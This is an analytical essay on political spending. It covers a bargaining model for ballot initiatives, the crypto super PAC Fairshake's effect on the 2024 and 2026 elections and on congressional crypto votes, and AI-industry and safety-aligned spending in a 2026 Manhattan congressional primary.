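A simple bargaining example, with invented numbers, shows why both sides may prefer a deal. An initiative would cost an industry $1 billion and is worth the same amount to its sponsor. It has a 60 percent chance of passing, and each side would spend $100 million on the campaign. By fighting, the industry expects to lose

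60% × $1 billion + $100 million = $700 million.

The sponsor expects to gain $600 million minus its own $100 million, or $500 million. Both sides would therefore do better with a law than with a campaign if the law is worth between $500 million and $700 million to the sponsor and costs the industry the same amount. If the initiative has only a 20 percent chance of passing, the range falls to $100 million to $300 million, so the sponsor can still get a deal, but for a much weaker law.

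A threat therefore depends on the sponsor having enough money to reach the ballot and a proposal popular enough to win. Of the 2,152 initiatives that Californians have submitted since 1911, 19 percent qualified and voters passed 35 percent of those, or about one in 15 of all submitted, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025). Mactaggart's threat was convincing because he already had the signatures. Common Sense's was less certain. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger AI protections for children, but Klaus and colleagues found Californians almost evenly split on whether they worried about family members using AI for companionship.

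Deals also fail when the two sides disagree about who is likely to win the vote. If the sponsor in the example thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will accept no less than $700 million. If the industry puts that chance at 40 percent, it will offer no more than $500 million, and the dispute will go to voters. Something similar may have happened in 2019, when lawmakers passed AB 5 despite the companies' $90 million pledge. Unions were powerful in the legislature and may have expected to win a ballot vote too.

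Uber and Lyft were more successful in Massachusetts, where they threatened to put a similar measure on the ballot. They dropped it in June 2024 as part of a settlement with the state attorney general, who had sued them over drivers' employment status. The companies agreed to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers $32.50 an hour, but did not have to make them employees.

A full ballot campaign makes more sense when lawmakers refuse to compromise, or when the sponsor mainly wants protection from future legislatures. Both reasons applied to Uber and Lyft in California. A compromise on AB 5 would have been cheaper, but any later majority could have repealed it.

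## Crypto money in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Cryptocurrency companies wanted new federal rules, but they could not write their own law and put it to voters, as Uber did in California, because there is no national ballot measure. They spent instead on electing the people who would write the rules. Their super PAC network, Fairshake, backed the winner in more than 90% of its races in both 2024 and 2026, by its own count, but most of those candidates were likely to win anyway. The money may have decided a few close races and primaries. It probably did not decide the two 2024 races that made Fairshake famous, in which it opposed Katie Porter and Sherrod Brown, and it failed to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026.

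### How Fairshake works

Fairshake has two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Fairshake's backers include the crypto exchange Coinbase, the crypto payments company Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Corporations supplied $82 million of the first $135 million Fairshake raised for the 2026 elections, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. Fairshake and its affiliates had $193 million on hand at the start of 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

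Fairshake can hold money centrally and pass it to an affiliate when it is needed for a particular race. In September 2026 it transferred more than $24 million to Defend American Jobs, which spent about the same amount that month on Ohio's Senate race, according to *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (Tomlin, 2026).

In 2024 the network spent $131 million on 71 congressional races, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. The Nation (2026) called the network's independent expenditures that year a record for an industry. In 2026 the network spent $154.5 million, and other crypto groups brought the industry's total to about $170 million.

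Crypto groups spend modest sums on most of the seats they target and very large sums on a few. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that their median spending per targeted seat was $367,000 in 2026, down from $817,000 in 2024. They spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats and $64 million on Ohio's Senate race. Some of the smaller sums went to incumbents who had voted for the industry's bills and were unlikely to lose.

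The network has also moved toward Republicans. In 2024, crypto groups spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, win Senate seats. In 2026 they spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election. Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). They spent nearly all the rest opposing an independent in Nebraska.

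The ads rarely mention crypto. In the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, ads and fliers from crypto and AI groups mostly promised to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, according to Matt Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (2026). Such ads could affect who wins but are unlikely to have changed what voters think about crypto.

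### Porter and Brown in 2024

Katie Porter, a House Democrat from California, ran for the Senate in 2024. She was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her before the March primary, on ads that attacked her over campaign donations and did not mention crypto.

California puts candidates from all parties on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, won 31.6 percent of the vote and Steve Garvey, a Republican, won 31.5 percent. Porter won 15.3 percent, so she would have needed about twice as many votes to reach the general election. Polls by the University of California, Berkeley had put her at 17 percent in January and 19 percent in late February, after the ads had begun. Over the same period, Garvey rose from 13 percent to 27 percent. Schiff's campaign had encouraged that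 rise by running ads that presented Garvey as his main conservative opponent.

Porter finished below her last poll, and the attack ads may have reduced her vote share by a few points. But most voters who left her over those ads would probably have chosen Schiff or another Democrat, and the candidate she needed to beat was Garvey. She would almost certainly have lost even if Fairshake had not spent against her.

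The defeat of Sherrod Brown, a three-term Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Banking Committee and distrusted crypto, is a harder case. The industry spent $40.1 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Brown lost by 50.1 percent to 46.5 while Trump carried the state by 11.2 points (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*). Fairshake took credit almost at once, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

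Sides and colleagues estimate that an extra vote in a Senate race costs about $200 on average. At that price, $40 million would add 200,000 votes, close to Brown's losing margin of 206,434, so the arithmetic seems at first to support the claim.

But the average comes mostly from ordinary races. Ohio's was one of the most expensive Senate contests ever, and an ad should have much less effect on voters who have already seen hundreds. Outside groups also generally pay more for airtime than candidates do. Brown also faced a strong Republican vote. His margin was 7.6 points better than that of his party's presidential candidate, but it had to be more than 11 points better for him to win. Democratic senators also lost that year in Montana and Pennsylvania, which were not among the crypto industry's main targets.

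Polls don't show whether the crypto money caused Brown's defeat. He led in most of them over the summer, and the race tightened in the autumn while the crypto ads were running, but undecided voters in a Republican state also tend to return to the Republican nominee at that time. Without the crypto money, Brown would probably have lost by less, though he might have won narrowly.

Michigan's Senate race may have been the 2024 contest in which crypto money had the best chance of changing the winner. Elissa Slotkin won by about 19,000 votes. At the average cost per additional vote, the $10 million spent to help her would have gained her 50,000 votes, so it could have been decisive even if it was less than half as effective as usual. But her opponents also had well-funded allies, and she had led in most polls.

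### How safe seats produce a high win rate

After 2024, Fairshake cited its 91 percent win rate as evidence of what voters wanted. After the 2026 elections, a spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Her election-night guide had counted a general election as competitive if the forecaster Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party, and a primary as competitive if polls showed a close race. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. This total of 84 wins in 92 races is close to the network's own count.

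If a group wins all of its safe races, its win rate is

(safe races + competitive wins) ÷ (safe races + competitive races).

Fairshake's overall win rate in 2026 is (74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18), or 91 percent. The table changes only the number of safe races and keeps Fairshake's record in competitive races at 10 of 18.

| Safe races entered and won | Overall record | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 18 | 56% |
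| 18 | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| 74 (actual) | 84 of 92 | 91% |
| 150 | 160 of 168 | 95% |

Even if Fairshake had lost every competitive race, it could have advertised a win rate of 80 percent. Safe wins are also cheap. At $150,000 per race, the amount spent on each of 26 seats in 2026, a group could enter 74 safe races for about $11 million, which is less than Fairshake spent in Nebraska.

The 2024 figure probably had the same cause. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) compares the endorsements of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, with the 2024 forecasts. Of the candidates the group endorsed, 82 percent had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. Its list differed from Fairshake's, but the two groups backed the same kind of candidate.

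White also calculated that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed candidates who lost. Counting dollars keeps safe seats with little spending from dominating the result, but a single expensive race still can. Three lost general elections accounted for $58.6 million of the roughly $77 million that went to losing causes, and nearly all of that was in Ohio. If only the Ohio result had been different, the share of money behind losers would have fallen below a fifth, even if the ads had been no more effective elsewhere.

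### Brown's return in 2026

In 2026 Brown ran in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat against Jon Husted, a Republican the governor had appointed to the seat. On September 21, days after Senate Democrats blocked the industry's main bill, Fairshake confirmed that it would spend $30 million against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). Fairshake later spent far more than that.

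Grigera Naón reported that crypto groups in Ohio spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, for a total of $64 million. Some reports put the total at $40 million because they leave out the money spent opposing Brown. Figures from October are lower because the groups were still spending. The total also includes spending by crypto committees other than Fairshake, such as the Winklevoss twins' Digital Freedom Fund. Fairshake's own share must have been below $58.6 million, which is what it spent on all three general-election races it lost.

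Brown won by 50.2 percent to 44.9, a margin of about 250,000 votes. In *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, Lang and Price (2026) called the result the crypto industry's greatest blow of the night and reported that lobbyists were asking whether the industry had backed the right candidates.

Crypto ads could have moved many votes toward Husted and still left him well short, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who took eight Senate seats in states that Trump had carried two years earlier. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor in Ohio was the collapse in Trump's popularity.

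Other races on the same ballot give a rough idea of how much the ads could have done. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, won by nearly eight points (Kasler, 2026, *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results*). Brown won by a little over five. If he would otherwise have matched her margin, something reduced his by two or three points, and the crypto ads are one possible cause. But Acton's opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, may have been weaker than Husted. Brown also did better than the Democrats running for attorney general, treasurer and secretary of state, who won by between half a point and three and a half points.

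Polls are also consistent with a small effect. Five pollsters surveyed Ohio in the seven weeks before Fairshake's announcement and again after it. Between each pollster's last survey before the announcement and its last one afterward, Brown's lead shrank in four cases and grew in one. It fell by an average of 1.6 points, which is smaller than the polls' margins of error and includes the effect of everything else that happened in the campaign.

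The average price of $200 per vote looks doubtful for this race. At that price, the crypto groups' $64 million would have bought Husted 320,000 votes, and without it Brown would have won by about 570,000 votes, or 12 points. That is possible, since Brown ran far ahead of his party in 2024, but it is more likely that votes cost much more than average in a race where total advertising passed $500 million. The same was probably true in 2024, which further weakens Fairshake's claim to have unseated Brown.

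Other donors might also have acted differently if crypto groups had stayed out. Outside groups spent more than $200 million for Husted and $97 million for Brown. Crypto groups supplied roughly 30 percent of the outside spending for Husted, and other Republican groups might have replaced some of that money. Brown's own campaign had raised $68 million by mid-October, more than three times as much as Husted's, and the attacks on Brown may have helped him raise it.

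*Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) listed the cost of living and the spread of data centers as major issues in the campaign. Davis-Diver heard Brown tell supporters in Toledo that the "crypto/data center crowd" was spending against him because he would take them on. A backlash against the spending could have offset part of what the ads gained, as may have happened to Amazon in Seattle, but no evidence shows how many voters it swayed.

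### Primaries and Nebraska

Crypto money did better in primaries, where the candidates usually all belong to the same party, so a Democratic landslide can't hide or exaggerate the money's effect. White found that crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, of which $30.8 million, or 64 percent, backed winners. Fairshake won 10 of its 18 competitive races but only one of the four that were general elections, which implies that it won nine of 14 primaries and runoffs.

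The winners included Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican whom crypto groups backed with nearly $8 million in his Senate primary, and three Democrats running for the House in Texas, Maryland and Georgia. Barr won the seat in November. Such success can last, because whoever wins the primary in a safe district may hold the seat for many years.

Fairshake did worse in the Illinois primaries. It spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who was running for an open Senate seat and won the nomination by nearly eight points. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator running for the House who had supported regulating crypto. At least four other groups spent against Ford or for his opponents, but he also won. The network did better in another House primary, where it spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, a state legislator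 with a similar record, who lost to Donna Miller.

These results fit the research on persuasion in primaries reasonably well, although even a larger effect may not be enough to stop a popular candidate. Nine wins in 14 races is still weak evidence that the money worked, because Fairshake would have done at least that well about one time in five if the money had no effect and each race were a coin toss. Fairshake may also be good at picking candidates who were already likely to win. Stratton's victory doesn't show that the ads against her had no effect on her vote, since her opponents had other sources of money and other weaknesses.

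Fairshake's one win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent challenging the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts sits on the Banking Committee, which handles crypto legislation, and Fairshake seems to have wanted to keep an ally there. It was probably not punishing a critic, since Osborn had spoken favorably about crypto.

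Relative to population, Fairshake spent more in Nebraska than all crypto groups together spent in Ohio. It spent nearly $7 for each of Nebraska's roughly two million residents, compared with about $5 per resident in Ohio. Ricketts kept his seat in a year when Republicans lost Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, which makes this the most plausible case of crypto money saving a general-election candidate in 2026.

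Nebraska is also more Republican than those states. Trump won it by about 20 points in 2024, compared with 18 in South Carolina, 16 in Kansas and 14 in Texas. A swing large enough to defeat Republicans in the other three could have fallen short in Nebraska even if Fairshake had spent nothing there. Osborn had lost a Senate race there by less than seven points in 2024, so Ricketts had reason to expect a difficult opponent and time to prepare.

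### Whether the money failed

White's headline that crypto "lost the midterms" fairly describes the industry's most expensive bets, but those losses are weaker evidence of what money can do. About three-quarters of crypto spending in 2026 favored Republicans, so a Democratic landslide would have produced many losses whether or not the ads worked. The three Fairshake-backed candidates who lost competitive general elections were all Republican incumbents: Husted, Bill Huizenga in Michigan, and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets.

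Fairshake's record of 10 wins in 18 competitive races is too short to show whether its money affected the results. If the money had no effect and each race was a coin toss, Fairshake would have won 10 or more of them 41 percent of the time. If the money raised the chance of winning each race to 65 percent, which would be a large effect, Fairshake would still have won 10 or fewer 27 percent of the time. Both calculations treat the races as independent, but a national swing moves many of them together, so the record is even less informative than these figures suggest.

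Dividing races into safe and competitive can also hide an effect of the spending, because polls and ratings taken late in a campaign already reflect the ads that voters have seen. If Fairshake's early spending turned an even primary into a comfortable lead, the race would count as safe. This probably describes few of the 74, since many were incumbents in districts that their party dominates, but it means that a perfect record in safe races doesn't prove that the money had no effect there.

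Two elections show that about $64 million could not defeat an established candidate when the national mood favored his party. They give no good reason to credit Fairshake with Porter's defeat, and only a weak reason to credit it with Brown's in 2024. They don't rule out that such spending shifts the vote by one or two points in a general election, or by several in a primary. Shifts of that size would rarely change the winner, but they could in a race as close as Slotkin's.

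Researchers could get better evidence by applying the neighboring-county method of Sides and colleagues to both of Brown's races. If the ads worked, Brown should have done worse relative to other Democrats on the same ballot in counties where more of the ads aired.

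## How Congress voted on crypto after the spending began

Fairshake could have changed laws without changing who won elections, if enough lawmakers feared being its next target. The evidence from their votes is mixed. More Senate Democrats voted for a crypto bill after the 2024 elections, and the increase was steepest among those about to run again. But House Democrats backed the industry's main bill at nearly the same rate before and after those elections, and no Senate Democrat voted to advance that bill in September 2026, seven weeks before the midterms.

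### Four measures and eight votes

The first measure was a resolution to cancel accounting guidance that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued in 2022. The guidance told companies holding crypto for customers to record a matching liability on their balance sheets. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren defended the guidance as a way to show investors the risks of theft and bankruptcy. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, replied that it could force banks to hold as much as a dollar of capital for every dollar of customers' crypto. Both chambers passed the resolution in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed it and the House failed to override him.

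The Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, or FIT21, would have divided oversight of crypto between the SEC and a much smaller agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC would have regulated a token as a commodity if no one controlled the digital ledger behind it. Among other conditions, the issuer would have had to hold less than 20 percent of the tokens or voting power, according to Congress Docket's *Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act* (2024). The House passed FIT21, but the Senate never voted on it.

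The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold reserves and follow rules against money laundering. Stablecoins are tokens that companies promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The CLARITY Act, the successor to FIT21, would have given the CFTC most of the authority over crypto. Critics saw that as a way to avoid the SEC's closer scrutiny, but the industry denied this, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

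| Vote | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting resolution, House, May 8, 2024 | 228–182 | 21 (10%) | 207 |
| Accounting resolution, Senate, May 16, 2024 | 60–38 | 12 (24%) | 48 |
| FIT21, House, May 22, 2024 | 279–136 | 71 (35%) | 208 |
| GENIUS, Senate vote to advance, May 8, 2025 | 48–49 (60 needed) | 0 | 48 |
| GENIUS, Senate passage, June 17, 2025 | 68–30 | 18 (39%) | 50 |
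| GENIUS, House, July 17, 2025 | 308–122 | 102 (48%) | 206 |
| CLARITY, House, July 17, 2025 | 294–134 | 78 (37%) | 216 |
| CLARITY, Senate vote to advance, September 15, 2026 | 49–50 (60 needed) | 0 | 49 |

The percentages are shares of the Democrats who voted, and the Senate figures include independents aligned with the party. The party counts for FIT21 and the July 2025 votes come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, May 22nd, 2024* (2024) and *Thursday, July 17th, 2025* (2025). The Block's *US Senate passes measure withdrawing SEC accounting bulletin* gives the Democratic count for the first vote.

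Senate Democrats reversed themselves twice on the GENIUS Act within about three months. The Banking Committee approved it 18–6 in March 2025 with five Democrats in favor. In early May nine Democrats, including four of those five, said they would not vote to advance the bill as written. By then World Liberty Financial, a crypto company tied to President Trump's family, had released a stablecoin. Trump stood to profit from the stablecoin's use in a $2 billion deal between an Emirati state-owned firm and the exchange Binance, as White noted in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*. All the Democrats present voted to block the bill on May 8, but eleven days later 16 of them voted to advance a revised version.

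The CLARITY Act ran into similar objections but did not overcome them. Democrats delayed a vote in August 2026, and in September the bill fell 11 votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026), though one, Thom Tillis, did so for procedural reasons.

### The case for deterrence

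The timing is consistent with the spending having influenced votes. Fairshake took credit for the November 2024 defeat of Sherrod Brown, who had voted against the accounting resolution. Seven months later, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, up from the 12 who had supported the resolution. Some of the increase came from new members, but eight senators who had opposed the resolution voted for the act: Catherine Cortez Masto, John Fetterman, Maggie Hassan, Martin Heinrich, Jon Ossoff, Alex Padilla, Mark Warner and Raphael Warnock. Four others, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, had supported the resolution but voted against the act.

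If fear caused the shift, the shift should be largest among senators about to face voters and absent among those retiring. The table breaks down the same two votes by when each senator would next face an election. The 2024 data come from the Congressional Record and the 2025 data from White's list of the votes.

| Democratic senators | For the accounting resolution, May 2024 | For the GENIUS Act, June 2025 |
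|---|---|---|
| Running at the next election | 4 of 16 (25%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Leaving at the next election | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Not up until a later election | 7 of 28 (25%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |

(One of the 47 senators did not vote in June 2025 and counts here as not supporting the bill.)

Before the 2024 elections, senators who were about to run supported the crypto industry no more often than senators whose next election was years away. After the elections, support rose by 31 percentage points among those about to run and by 13 points among the others, as we would expect if the industry's spending deterred senators from opposing it.

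But the groups are tiny, and two senators account for the whole difference. If Ossoff and Warner had voted no again, support among those about to run would have risen by only 8 points. Ossoff represents Georgia, a closely divided state, and had good reason to fear a well-funded attack in 2026. But Georgia's other Democratic senator, Warnock, made the same switch and was not up for reelection until 2028, so something about the state or the bill may have persuaded both. Warner sat on the Banking Committee and helped negotiate the text.

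The fact that none of the four retiring senators voted yes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three of them had already voted against the industry in 2024, before they announced that they were leaving. Only Gary Peters of Michigan switched to no. If the five yes votes had been distributed at random among the 13 senators whose seats were up in 2026, there would have been about a one in ten chance that none came from the four retirees.

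Fairshake's critics have no doubt that lawmakers were afraid. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of the groups' dominance, though this is her judgment, not the result of a study. Davis-Diver (2026) reported in *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry* that the industry hoped its $136 million war chest would scare enough Democrats into supporting the CLARITY Act before the August recess. That is evidence that the industry tried to frighten senators, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

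Senators' own explanations don't help much in determining whether fear of the industry's spending affected their votes. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, the senior Democrat on the digital assets subcommittee, said in the *Gallego Statement on GENIUS Act Cloture Vote* that he had opposed advancing the bill because Republicans refused him more time to negotiate. That may well be his whole reason, but a senator who later voted yes out of fear would also have cited improvements to the text.

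The threat of crypto spending should have been more effective in the CLARITY Act vote. According to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), Fairshake had more money than in 2024, the election was near, and the industry regularly warned of a repeat of Ohio. Ossoff still voted no in the middle of his reelection campaign. So did Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, whom crypto groups had supported in 2024, although neither would face voters again until 2030.

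Deterrence theory can explain this result if senators cared more about this vote than about being attacked. By the count Davis-Diver cites, Trump had made at least $1.4 billion from crypto in his second term, so a yes vote could have looked to Democratic voters like a favor to him. A united party also gave Fairshake too many targets to punish. Nearly all the money it spent opposing Democrats in 2026 went to Ohio and Illinois, and neither Brown nor the candidates it attacked in Illinois had been in the Senate to vote on the bill. But because the theory can fit both 18 Democratic votes and none, the vote totals alone can't show that it is right.

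### Other explanations

Some Democrats favored the industry's bills before Fairshake had much money to threaten anyone with. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a broad crypto bill with Lummis in June 2022. A House committee approved the accounting resolution on February 29, 2024, five days before Katie Porter lost her primary. Flook (2024) reported in *Resolution Nixing SEC Crypto Accounting Guidance Clears House Committee* that the measure already had a Democratic cosponsor. Gallego voted for the resolution that May as a House member, months before crypto groups paid for ads in his Senate race.

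The House votes on FIT21 and the CLARITY Act are the closest thing to a repeated vote, since both bills divided crypto oversight between the same two agencies. The share of House Democrats in support rose from 35 percent for FIT21 in May 2024 to 37 percent for the CLARITY Act in July 2025. If Brown's defeat had frightened many of them, the increase should have been larger, because every House member faces voters every two years. The comparison is imperfect because Fairshake had already attacked Porter before the first vote, so some of the 71 Democrats who supported FIT21 may have been responding to that.

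In the House, 21 Democrats voted for the accounting resolution, and 71 voted for FIT21 14 days later. Fear of Fairshake can't explain the increase, because the group's resources hardly changed in those two weeks. The White House had threatened to veto the resolution but not FIT21, and a bill that created new rules was probably easier for a Democrat to defend than a resolution that only removed an SEC safeguard.

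Trump's support mattered more for what the executive branch did than for Republican votes in Congress. All but three of the 211 Republicans who voted on FIT21 supported it in May 2024, when his embrace of crypto was just beginning, so the industry had few votes left to gain among them. But he could change the SEC, which withdrew the accounting guidance in January 2025, days after he took office. That gave the industry the result Biden's veto had denied it. NPR noted that crypto regulation can change with control of the White House, which is one reason the industry wanted its rules in a statute.

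Trump could also persuade Republicans on procedural votes. On July 15, 2025, 13 of them joined Democrats to block the House from taking up the crypto bills, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, July 15th, 2025* (2025). Trump met with holdouts that evening, and two days later every Republican who voted on the CLARITY Act supported it. His involvement reduced support among Democrats, for whom his family's crypto income was a major objection to the GENIUS Act in May 2025 and to the CLARITY Act in 2026.

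Lobbying by banks fits the Senate results rather well. Banking groups wanted the accounting guidance removed because it discouraged banks from holding crypto, and the resolution passed easily. Banks and crypto companies disagreed on the CLARITY Act. The GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest, but crypto exchanges can still offer rewards to customers who hold the tokens. Banks worried that savers would move their deposits. Three Republicans, including Susan Collins of Maine, said they voted no because of the effect on community banks' lending. Their votes did not decide the outcome, since even a united Republican party would have needed seven Democrats.

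Senators could also point to real changes in the GENIUS Act. The nine Democrats who withdrew their support in May 2025 had asked for stronger rules on money laundering, foreign issuers and national security. The revised bill partly met these demands and limited large technology companies' ability to issue stablecoins, but it did nothing to stop Trump from profiting. Democrats may have negotiated successfully, or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with Fairshake and accepted modest changes as a reason to stop resisting. But members who only feared the industry would have had little reason to block its bill in the first place.

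Crypto ownership explains the swings less well. Before the CLARITY vote, Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR that "tens of millions of Americans" were investing in products without clear oversight. A large group of owners could make lawmakers generally friendlier to crypto, but their number doesn't change fast enough to explain why Senate Democrats went from no votes to 18 within six weeks, and back to none the following year. Davis-Diver also saw signs that supporting crypto had begun to hurt candidates in Democratic primaries.

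### A comparison that could settle it

A good study would start with lawmakers' positions before late 2023, when Fairshake announced its first large fund. Researchers could use cosponsorships, committee votes and public statements to match members who held similar views at the time. They would then measure how far positions shifted among the members Fairshake's network later supported, those it threatened and those it ignored.

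That comparison alone would still reflect which politicians Fairshake chose to support or oppose. Senate terms offer a way around this because a third of the seats come up every two years on a schedule that predates crypto, so a senator's distance from the next election has nothing to do with the industry. The table of 2024 and 2025 votes applies this idea in its simplest form, but a serious study would need more data. With only nine Democratic senators running in 2026, a single vote changes the result by 11 percentage points. Researchers could add amendments, cosponsorships and letters to regulators, as well as House members whose primaries ranged from uncontested to close.

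They would also need to check votes on other financial bills. If senators facing reelection moved 18 points further toward the crypto industry than their colleagues did, as in the table, but also moved 15 points further toward banks on unrelated bills, only about 3 points could be attributed to Fairshake. The rest would look like politicians' usual caution before an election.

### Since the 2026 elections

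Democrats blocked the CLARITY Act seven weeks before Fairshake's losses in November, so the losses did not cause the bill's defeat, though they may have made a revival less likely. DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit called passage before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 possible but unlikely, in a report described in Bulusu's *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (2026). *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*, a newsletter by the crypto research regulation lab (2026), described the bill as dead in its current form. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins, it will expire and supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

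White argues that the losses have greatly weakened the crypto groups' influence over Congress. It is too soon to tell from lawmakers' conduct. The most visible change is that Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee. That follows from Democrats' new majority, and she opposed the industry long before Brown won. What the Democrats who voted for the GENIUS Act do next will be better evidence. Davis-Diver reported that the industry's usual allies in the party still shared the CLARITY Act's broad aims. If they now insist on much stricter terms even after Trump's business interests are addressed, fear of Fairshake may have been holding them back. If they support a similar bill once it restricts his profits, their stated objections in 2026 were probably their real ones.

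## The 2026 primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future, the largest acceleration-aligned super PAC network, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan, had led the effort to pass New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Safety-aligned groups spent more than twice as much to help him as the network spent against him, making this the only race in which both AI camps spent heavily on the same candidate. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 39 percent to 35. The network's spending may have cost him votes, but AI money as a whole probably did not change the winner. The industry gained little from the result itself because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

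### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data analysis company Palantir. He quit during President Trump's first term over what he said were concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement, according to Newsday. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in the seat.

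Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores on November 17. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China, and called for one national framework, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores said the group's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

Targeting Bores made more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to win the seat for a friend of the industry. The district is so liberal that the researcher Morten Bay told Newsday it was a strange place for groups with Trump-friendly donors to invest. Vlasto had advised Fairshake, the crypto network, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In an interview for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who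 runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said he believed Leading the Future wanted other politicians to know that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

Bores used the announcement to ask for donations the same morning. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which favors tighter regulation, said that day that the attacks strengthened his reputation as a champion of AI safety.

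### What the ads said

One of Leading the Future's early ads warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU reported. By February 2026 the group had also spent $1 million on an ad that attacked Bores for his work at Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's major donors, co-founded Palantir.

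*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to potential supporters, argued that the attack ads avoided AI safety because Leading the Future's position on it was so unpopular. That is plausible, since a March NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters nationwide thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and many Manhattan Democrats would have disliked Palantir for its work on immigration enforcement under Trump. Fairshake's ads had rarely mentioned crypto either. An ad about Palantir could cost Bores votes but was unlikely to turn anyone against AI regulation.

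The first super PAC to help Bores was Dream NYC, which began running ads in early February. All its money through the end of 2025 came from one Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the safety-aligned Public First network, became his largest backer. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, set up a third group, You Can Push Back. Ads for Bores presented him as standing up to Big Tech and to right-wing billionaires who wanted to buy the seat.

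It is unclear how much of this money came from Anthropic. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million between April and June from Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million, but Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday that it had already raised $30 million from other organizations.

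Bores's rivals used this support against him. In a June debate, Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy, said Bores was "in the pocket of big tech". NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* reports that Lasher said he could handle AI regulation better because no big AI company was backing him. The safety-aligned money may therefore have lost Bores some votes, though no poll measured this.

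### How much each side spent

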